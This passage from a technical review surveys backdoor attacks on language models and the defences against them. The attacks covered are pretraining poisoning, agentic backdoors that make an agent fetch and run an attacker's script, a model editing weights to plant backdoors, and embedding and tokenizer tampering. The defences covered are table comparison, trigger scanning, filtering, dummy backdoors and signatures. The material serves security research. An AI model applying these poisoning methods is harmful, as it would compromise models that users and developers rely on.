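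The count of 250 is specific to this attack, and making a model output gibberish is an easy goal. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two other tests. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that the trigger switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

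### Backdoors that reach the finished agent

The training that developers do after pretraining might remove a backdoor that came from web text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker can later change what the backdoor does by changing the script.

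The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Some poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose such as a software change note. The second kind usually worked better. The researchers suggest that it teaches the model a belief, which clean training on tool use doesn't correct.

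All the later training used clean data. The model was trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the final results for the prose documents. A test prompt counts as a success if the agent produces the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
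| A rare string of punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These figures look high because each prompt was given 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each attempt, a chance of about 8% would produce the 92.7%. An attacker may still need only one success, because an agent can encounter the same file path many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, their average benchmark scores were within one point of clean models' scores.

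Success rose with model size, although all three sizes trained on the same amount of text. The backdoor also took far more poison than the gibberish attack. The 0.1% rate comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues tried 0.0005% as well, or about 500,000 tokens, and report that the largest model's success rate stayed above zero. The finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant may therefore not hold for reliable attacks that plant complicated behaviours and have to survive later training.

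### Language models that write backdoors into weights

Attackers can also change weights without training. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave general-purpose language models the weights of a small neural network and asked them in plain English to add a backdoor. The models could inspect and change the weights, but they had no examples of the task and could not run the network or compute gradients.

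Five editing models each tried to plant a backdoor in a digit recogniser, an image classifier and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that sorted news articles. All five succeeded with the digit recogniser and four with the image classifier. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded with the Qwen model, while the other four achieved attack success rates of 3.45% or less.

Astra's edits had an attack success rate of 100% on all three networks. In the digit recogniser, Astra changed six weights, with no measured loss of accuracy. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, it changed 119,300 weights (0.02% of the total), and clean accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. In the image classifier, it changed 0.75% of the weights, and accuracy fell by 1.43 points.

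Wang and colleagues don't report how many requests failed, so their results show that the method can work but not how often. The Qwen model only had to choose among four news categories, and the trigger word always came at the end of the article. Separate tests in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that older weight-editing attacks lost much of their effect on modern open models. It is therefore still unclear whether a language model can write a reliable backdoor into a large chat model.

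### EmbedX and TFLexAttack

EmbedX combines an adversarial embedding with weight poisoning. After training the vector and before linking real tokens to it, Yan and colleagues also train the model's weights with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of fine-tuning, on both clean and poisoned examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

The clean loss is back because this step changes weights that the model uses for every input.

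Once the vector is trained, linking another token to it is quick. On BLOOM-7B, an open multilingual model, the first trigger took 4,287 seconds and the second took 0.55 seconds. Adding a second trigger by retraining with BadNets took 428 seconds. Changing embeddings instead of training the weights saves this time, so the saving applies to SOS as well.

Training the vector first also makes the weight poisoning more effective. On a six-class emotion task, Yan and colleagues' attack succeeded 100% of the time on both BLOOM and Llama 2 with a trained vector, but only 18.5% of the time on BLOOM and 32.5% on Llama 2 with a random one. It is less clear how much the weight training adds. In a comparison with attacks that change only embeddings, EmbedX succeeded 99.0% of the time, against 90.5% for the method in *Soft Prompt Threats* and 72.5% for the 2021 attack by Wenkai Yang and colleagues. However,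 Yan and colleagues tested their own versions of the rival methods, which differ from EmbedX in more than weight training.

EmbedX lasted longer than BadNets under further fine-tuning. After 2,000 extra examples, EmbedX still succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 75% for BadNets, and after 3,000 the rates were 87% and 64%. However, the fine-tuning also badly damaged the models. EmbedX's accuracy on clean inputs fell from 96% after 1,000 examples to 48% after 3,000. Few users would keep a model that inaccurate, so the result at 3,000 examples matters little in practice.

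TFLexAttack, by contrast, changes no weights at all, not even an embedding. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, alter the tokenizer's dictionary, which gives each token the number of its row in the embedding table. The vector that the model receives for a word $w$ is

$$e(w) = E_{\mathrm{id}(w)}$$

SOS changes the trigger word's row in the embedding matrix $E$, while TFLexAttack changes $\mathrm{id}(w)$, the number the tokenizer assigns to the word $w$. If the attacker swaps the dictionary entries for "good" and a negative word, the model receives the negative word in place of "good" and misclassifies the review. A second version makes the tokenizer insert extra words next to the trigger, so that, for example, the model receives "good Obama" instead of "Obama".

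On SST-2, swapping the entries for "good" and "great" succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on three classifiers. All of the paper's SST-2 success rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests the test used only about 32 sentences. When the task was to find names in text, swapping the entries for three names always succeeded, because the model never received the original name.

The attack needs no training, but it can only make the model treat the trigger as existing words, so it can't plant a vector trained to cause a jailbreak or copy a system prompt. The swap also replaces the other word's meaning. In the sentiment tests, swapping lowered the score on clean text by 0.74 points on average.

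### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods and omits the mixed cases. "No experiment" means none of the studies discussed so far provides a result.

| | Embedding row | Poisoned soft prompt | Poisoned training data | Retrained weights | Weights written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's parameters, and victims who load the altered file | The model's parameters, and victims who load the prompt | A way to get text into the training data | The model's parameters, and victims who load the altered file | The model's parameters, and victims who load the altered file |
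| Attacker's data | Ten pairs for most SOS attacks | Clean and triggered examples | 250 documents for gibberish, far more for a reliable agent backdoor | Clean and triggered examples | None, only an instruction |
| Computation | About 100 updates to one vector | Prompt training on a frozen model | Almost none for the attacker, because the victim trains the model | 26 to 97 minutes for BadNets on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | No measurement |
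| Parameters changed | One row, or 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 | None in the model | Potentially all | Nearly all | From six numbers to 0.75% of the model in Astra's edits |
| Triggers | Chosen tokens | Words or sentence structures | Strings, file paths or input length | Words, image patches or topics | A word or an image patch |
| Behaviour | Fixed text, styles, false claims, jailbreaks, prompt stealing | Wrong labels, or refusals in one system | Gibberish, language switching, jailbreaks, harmful commands | Wrong labels, fixed text, biased answers | Wrong labels |
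| Effect on clean inputs | None with separate input and output tables; no experiment on text generators with a shared table | Usually within about one point, but up to 11 | Within one point on benchmarks for the agents | Under one point for RIPPLES on SST-2, up to 9.8 for BadNet | From a slight gain to a loss of 1.43 points in Astra's edits |
| Survival of fine-tuning | Yes for BERT classifiers; no experiment on chat models | No experiment on fixed prompts | Yes for the agents | Yes for RIPPLES, usually for BadNet | No experiment |
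| Transfer | Rarely works in another model | No experiment between models | The same attack worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Partly survived a change of task in the street-sign test | No experiment |

The success rates in these studies are not directly comparable, because getting a model to write gibberish, getting it to mislabel a review and getting it to run a command differ greatly in difficulty. A 100% success rate on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well an attack would do on the others.

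### Who has to touch the model?

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* classifies embedding edits as white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read and change the model's parameters. Data poisoning doesn't require that access. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who only puts text on the public web and doesn't know the model's design, its tokenizer or how the developer will train it. If the developer collects that text and trains on it, the training plants the backdoor.

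This difference matters most for closed models, which an outsider can't edit but may be able to poison through their training data. Souly and colleagues ran some of their fine-tuning experiments on the closed model GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They point out that there is less research on how practical it would be to poison a company's fine-tuning data, which often comes from contractors.

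In return, the data poisoner has less control over the attack. The attacker doesn't know which documents will survive the developer's filtering, and can't test the backdoor until the developer releases the model. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor but 100 were not, and an attacker who used too few would find out only after training had finished. An embedding attacker can test the vector on a private copy and publish the model only if the backdoor works.

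### What can serve as a trigger?

Weight poisoning can use anything the model can detect in its input as a trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input. A model receives information about the positions of its tokens so that it can process them in order, and it can learn to behave differently once the input passes a certain length. As few as 90 poisoned examples planted a reliable backdoor. In one version, the model reveals its system prompt when the input is long enough, so a user could trigger the backdoor by continuing a conversation.

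A topic can also be a trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes a method in which the attacker gives another model questions about, say, a politician, along with an instruction to describe that person negatively. The attacker then trains the target model on the questions and the biased answers, without the instruction. The trained model describes the politician negatively whenever the subject comes up, whatever words the user chooses. In more than 1,000 evaluations, topic triggers were generally better than token triggers, including EmbedX's, at producing negative bias. Neither kind was good at producing positive bias.

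An embedding row can't respond to a topic, because the model uses the row only when its token appears. The attacker could overwrite the rows for several words associated with the topic, but a paraphrase would avoid them, and the model would process those words incorrectly everywhere else. Sharing one table between input and output doesn't help the attacker target a topic, because the side effects would then appear on every topic.

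When an input contains the token, the vector's effect can depend on the rest of the text, so an attacker might be able to train a vector that acts only when the token appears alongside a certain subject. The SOS experiments didn't try this. Poisoned soft prompts allow a wider range of triggers because the model processes their vectors with every input. This is why *TrojFSP* could use a sentence structure as its trigger.

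### The price of a local change

If a model has separate input and output embedding tables, an attacker who changes only the trigger's input row can guarantee identical behaviour on inputs without the trigger. An attacker who retrains the weights can only test for side effects on a sample of inputs. Retraining to add a backdoor can also weaken earlier ones, while adding one in a separate embedding row does not. In Yan and colleagues' tests, retraining a model for new triggers lowered the success rate of the old ones by about 10% to 40%.

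The attacker's whole backdoor depends on that row, so restoring the original embedding removes it. A backdoor spread through many layers has no single row to restore. But counting changed parameters doesn't show how widely a backdoor is spread. Poisoned fine-tuning changed 99.84% of the numbers in the small Qwen model, while clean fine-tuning changed over 99.99% of them. A backdoor outside the embedding table can also be very small, as Astra's six-number edit shows. With an embedding-row attack, anyone who suspects a particular token at least knows which row to examine.

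## How can a poisoned embedding be found and removed?

An embedding-row attack is easy to find if the suspect file should be an exact copy of an official model, but harder to find in a fine-tuned or quantised copy. Newer detection and repair methods offer limited help so far, because researchers have mostly tested them on backdoors trained into the weights.

### Comparing the embedding tables

The direct check is to subtract the official embedding table $E$ from the suspect one, $E'$, and measure the length of each row of the result:

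$$D_i = \lVert E'_i - E_i \rVert$$

For Llama 2 this takes about 131 million subtractions (32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers), which a laptop can do in seconds without running the model. If the attacker changed one row of an otherwise exact copy, $D_i$ is positive for that row and zero for the other 31,999.

The 2021 attack keeps the row's original length, so sorting the rows by length wouldn't reveal it. Subtraction does, because the row's direction has changed. If the old and new rows have the same length and the angle between them is $\theta$, then

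$$D_i = 2\,\lVert E_i \rVert \sin(\theta/2).$$

At an angle of 60 degrees, the difference is as long as the row itself.

This check should also cover the tokenizers, because a new trigger token adds a row that the official table lacks, and TFLexAttack changes the tokenizer's dictionary without altering any row.

Comparing a copy's embedding table with the official one is most useful for altered copies, which offer something the official model doesn't. A user who can get the official table can usually get the whole official model, so they have little reason to keep a stranger's exact copy.

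### Fine-tuned and quantised copies

Benign fine-tuning can change thousands of rows in the embedding table, so a row that differs from the base model's isn't necessarily suspicious. If the fine-tuner kept the table frozen, any difference is still suspicious. Otherwise, the rows of common tokens usually change most.

A rare token with a large change is therefore more suspicious than a common one. *Fine-mixing* is a repair method for BERT that combines a suspect model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the result on a little clean data. *Fine-mixing* (2022) also includes a step called E-PUR, which cleans the embedding table. As Khilar describes it, E-PUR divides the size of each row's change by the logarithm of the word's frequency $f_i$:

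$$\text{score}_i = \frac{D_i}{\log f_i}$$

If two rows have each moved by 0.5, then with natural logarithms, a word that occurs 10 times scores 0.22, while one that occurs 100,000 times scores 0.04. In the results Khilar cites, a trigger word scored 0.4353 and ordinary words scored below 0.1. E-PUR then resets the outlying rows.

*Fine-mixing* is one of the few repair methods tested directly on an embedding attack, the 2021 embedding-row attack. A later method, *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), looks for individual parameters that a backdoor has probably altered. The paper also tests this method on the 2021 attack and concludes that it is robust. The backdoor may still work some of the time after the repair, since an ordinary trigger-word backdoor in the same tests still succeeded 24.71% of the time. Both papers used BERT-style classifiers, so they don't show how well the repairs would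 work on a chat model.

Quantisation causes a different problem, because rounding can slightly change every row. Many quantisation tools compress only the matrices in the transformer layers, and in those copies the table remains directly comparable. If a tool also rounds the table to evenly spaced values a distance $s$ apart, no number moves by more than $s/2$, so a row of $d$ numbers changes by at most

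$$D_i \le \frac{s}{2}\sqrt{d}.$$

For $s = 0.01$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the limit is 0.32, so rounding alone can't explain a larger difference. A more precise check is to quantise the official model with the same software and settings, then compare the two results.

### Restoring the official rows

If a model differs from the official release only in the poisoned embedding row, replacing that row with the official one removes the backdoor and restores the trigger token's normal meaning. If the attacker added a new token, the user can delete that token and its row.

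Replacing the whole embedding table of a fine-tuned model is riskier. Its other layers were trained with the new rows, so restoring the official ones may make its answers worse. Fine-tuners also sometimes add tokens, for example to mark where a user's message begins, and the official table has no rows for these. Resetting only the suspicious rows should do less harm, since benign fine-tuning barely changes a rare token's row.

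Restoring a token's embedding row may only partly repair a model attacked with EmbedX, which also trains the model's weights. The token would no longer map to the trained vector, but the altered weights would remain, and another token that the attacker had linked to the same vector might still trigger the backdoor.

### Trying every word

To find the trigger without the official table, Wenkai Yang and colleagues suggest inserting each rare word in the vocabulary, one at a time, into sentences from a small clean test set and comparing the model's accuracy for each word. Most words should barely affect a good classifier. A trigger would send every review to the same class, which would lower accuracy to 50% in a set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The researchers expect this method to uncover most trigger words but don't report testing it.

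A full scan of Llama 2's vocabulary with 20 prompts per token takes

$$32{,}000 \times 20 = 640{,}000 \text{ runs}.$$

A classifier finishes each run in one pass, while a chat model has to write an answer. At 50 tokens per answer, the scan produces 32 million tokens, which takes about nine hours at 1,000 tokens a second. That is practical for a company, but if the backdoor activates only when two trigger tokens appear together, there are about a billion ordered pairs to try, too many for a full scan.

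The outputs of a chat model are also harder to judge than labels. A backdoor that produces a fixed sentence is easy to spot, because the model gives the same answer to 20 unrelated prompts. A backdoor that inserts a false claim about an election may be visible only when the prompt is about that election. Prompt stealing has no visible effect unless the test includes a system prompt. The tester therefore needs some idea of what the backdoor does before choosing the prompts.

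Harmless tokens can also look suspicious by chance. Suppose an ordinary token gets past the model's refusals on 5% of harmful requests. If a scan runs 20 independent tests per token and flags any token with at least five successes, it would flag about 0.26% of ordinary tokens, or about 80 across the vocabulary. Raising the threshold to ten successes would remove almost all of these false alarms, and a trigger that works 60% of the time, like the one-vector jailbreak on Llama 2, would still be flagged in about 87% of scans.

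Comparing the tables first would make the scan much shorter. If a fine-tuned copy has 100 rows with unusual changes, testing only those tokens takes 2,000 runs. The tester can then swap in the official row and repeat any test that gave a strange result. If the behaviour stops, the altered row caused it. Combining the two methods this way follows from how the attack works, but it doesn't appear to have been tested in published work.

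### A large test of token scanning

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a similar scan on chat models with backdoors planted by fine-tuning. They released about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors stop the model from refusing harmful requests or make it label them as safe. Others make its answers negative, in general or about one famous person. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a matching clean model to show what normal results look like.

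In the benchmark, the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a trusted original, and doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it is. The scan tries each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on about 150 prompts, then ranks the candidates by attack success rate. This takes about 3.6 million runs for one backdoor.

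The scan recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three gradient-based search methods never found it and instead found other strings that jailbreak the model, much as GCG does with a clean model.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers always included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. One trigger was a phrase about the year, which a defender who tried only single tokens would miss. The experiment shows that a real trigger stands out once a defender tries it, but the researchers didn't test whether a defender would think to try it.

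This matters less for an embedding-row attack with one trigger token, because a scan of the whole vocabulary always includes that token. The scan would therefore probably work on SOS, although Hughes and colleagues didn't test an attack that changes only embeddings.

Another of their warning signs is that some of the backdoored models became easier to jailbreak in general or scored unusually on a test of truthfulness. This probably wouldn't help, because a model with separate input and output tables that was poisoned by SOS would show neither change on text without the trigger.

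### Filtering the input

ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, checks the user's text instead of the model. It measures how unlikely a sentence is with and without each word, using a separate language model. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$, the word's suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

Suppose a sentence has a perplexity of 300, and removing one strange word lowers it to 60. That word's score is the drop in perplexity, 240, and ONION deletes the word if its score is above the chosen limit. The filtered sentence then goes to the protected model.

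Ziqing Yang and colleagues tested ONION on SOS because most other defences for language models were made for classifiers and need labels. It removed 99% of one trigger but as little as 3% of others. ONION can therefore stop some attacks, but users can't rely on it to make a poisoned model safe. It checks only the text, not the words' embedding vectors. The poisoned embedding also stays in the model, so every input must pass through the filter, which may delete unusual names and technical terms along with triggers.

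### Reading a trigger from the layers

Khilar's method looks for a trigger without running the suspect model. It measures how fine-tuning has changed each early layer's response to each token. For a group of matrices $\mathcal{M}$ in a layer, token $k$ gets the score

$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \Delta W^M x[k] \rVert$$

where $\Delta W^M$ is the change in matrix $M$, and $x[k]$ is the vector that reaches it when the trusted original model processes the token. A high score suggests that fine-tuning taught the layer to treat that token differently.

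The raw scores are misleading because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning. Between two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this by fine-tuning several clean models and working out each token's usual mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the top-ranked token. For each of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, that token was part of the trigger. The method failed when the attacker trained the backdoor to defeat it, and Khilar didn't test models above half a billion parameters. Finding the trigger this way also doesn't make the backdoor easy to remove. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

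Khilar kept the embedding table frozen in every test, so the results don't cover embedding-row attacks. The method can't detect such an attack in an otherwise exact copy, because every $\Delta W^M$ is zero and all tokens get the same score. It also reports only tokens with at least three letters, which would rule out the default SOS trigger, "é".

The same correction might help with the embedding table of a fine-tuned copy. A defender could fine-tune a few clean models, record how much each row normally changes, and look for rows that changed far more in the suspect model. This is an inference from Khilar's design that the experiments didn't test. Besides SOS, the method could be tried on TrojFM, another realistic attack, which Khilar cites. TrojFM changed only the trigger tokens' rows in Llama-3-8B and succeeded 93.5% to 98.3% of the time.

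### Retraining the model to ignore a backdoor

BEEAR, a 2024 defence by Zeng and colleagues, tries to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. It assumes that triggers push the model's internal vectors in a similar direction on many different prompts. BEEAR searches for one shift $\delta$ that produces the unwanted behaviour when added to those vectors:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\, y_{\text{bad}}\big)$$

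BEEAR then trains the model to behave well even with $\delta^*$ added, and repeats the two steps. The paper calls these vectors embeddings, but they come from inside the model and are not rows of the embedding table.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor and then trained it away. They found that different jailbreak triggers changed a model's internal vectors in similar directions, especially in the middle and later layers. The cosine similarity there was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

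To repair a downloaded model, the researchers first plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, "BadMagic". They fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger, each paired with a harmful answer, and add examples of refusals so that the model keeps refusing requests without it. They then train the model to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". This training also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because the two backdoors share some internal mechanisms.

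The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, then a usefulness score out of 10 assigned by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Defence | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 / 5.30 | 92.93 / 5.21 | 77.78 / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 / 5.40 | 87.88 / 5.44 | 24.24 / 5.32 |
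| Quantising to 4 bits | 82.83 / 5.12 | 87.88 / 4.91 | 68.69 / 4.84 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 / 1.59 | 58.59 / 4.74 | 16.16 / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01 / 5.44 | 7.07 / 5.42 | 2.02 / 5.19 |

BEEAR nearly removed the first backdoor but made the model almost useless. The dummy backdoor did much better. It also reduced attack success to 3.03% or less on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, though Mistral's usefulness score fell by about half a point. Each success rate comes from only 99 requests, and the researchers counted refusals by looking for certain phrases.

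The defender has to know what the hidden backdoor does. For example, a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim could plant several dummy backdoors, though this would take more computation and might harm the model.

These experiments used backdoors planted by fine-tuning, not by changing a single embedding row. An SOS jailbreak might cause similar changes in the later layers, so either defence could weaken it. This is only a guess, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey, reports that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked on attacks from another. It also lists attacks in embedding space as an open problem. Even if a defence worked, the poisoned row might remain in the table. If the official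 row is available, restoring it is simpler than either method.

### Checking who published the file

Ziqing Yang and colleagues advise users to check where a model comes from. Comparing checksums helps only if the attacker can't also replace the published checksum, which someone who controls the whole download page could do.

A digital signature gives better protection. The publisher calculates the file's checksum and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file, so the check fails if an embedding row is changed later. The user still needs the publisher's public key from a reliable source. The signature should cover the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights.

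Neither check shows whether the publisher is honest. Someone who poisons a quantised copy of Llama 2 can sign the result with their own key, and the signature will be valid. An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor, for example because its training data was poisoned.

The publisher of a quantised copy can offer stronger evidence by naming the official model, the software and the settings used. If the conversion always gives the same result, anyone can repeat it and compare the checksums. Fine-tuning is harder to verify this way because repeating it requires the training data and often gives slightly different weights.

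### What to check in a soft prompt file

A shared soft prompt has no official original to compare it with, because its maker trained it from scratch. Two clean prompts for the same task can also contain completely different numbers. Comparing the vectors with real tokens doesn't help much either, since Lester and colleagues found that even a clean soft prompt's nearest words make little sense in sequence.

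A user can check that the file contains only vectors of the right size and no program code. A signature can confirm who made it. Testing the prompt on ordinary examples helps judge its quality but is a poor test for backdoors, because most of the poisoned prompts in *PPT* were about as accurate as clean ones.

Trying every word as a trigger is more promising. Most known attacks of this kind target classifiers, so the tester can load the suspect prompt, insert one word at a time into labelled texts, and look for a word that makes the model put them all in the same class. This should find a trigger such as "cf", but not the sentence structures that Zheng and colleagues used. This method extends the 2021 proposal, and the attack studies don't test it.

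A backdoor is easier to remove than to detect, because deleting the soft prompt removes it. The user can then train a replacement on their own labelled examples or write the instructions in plain text.
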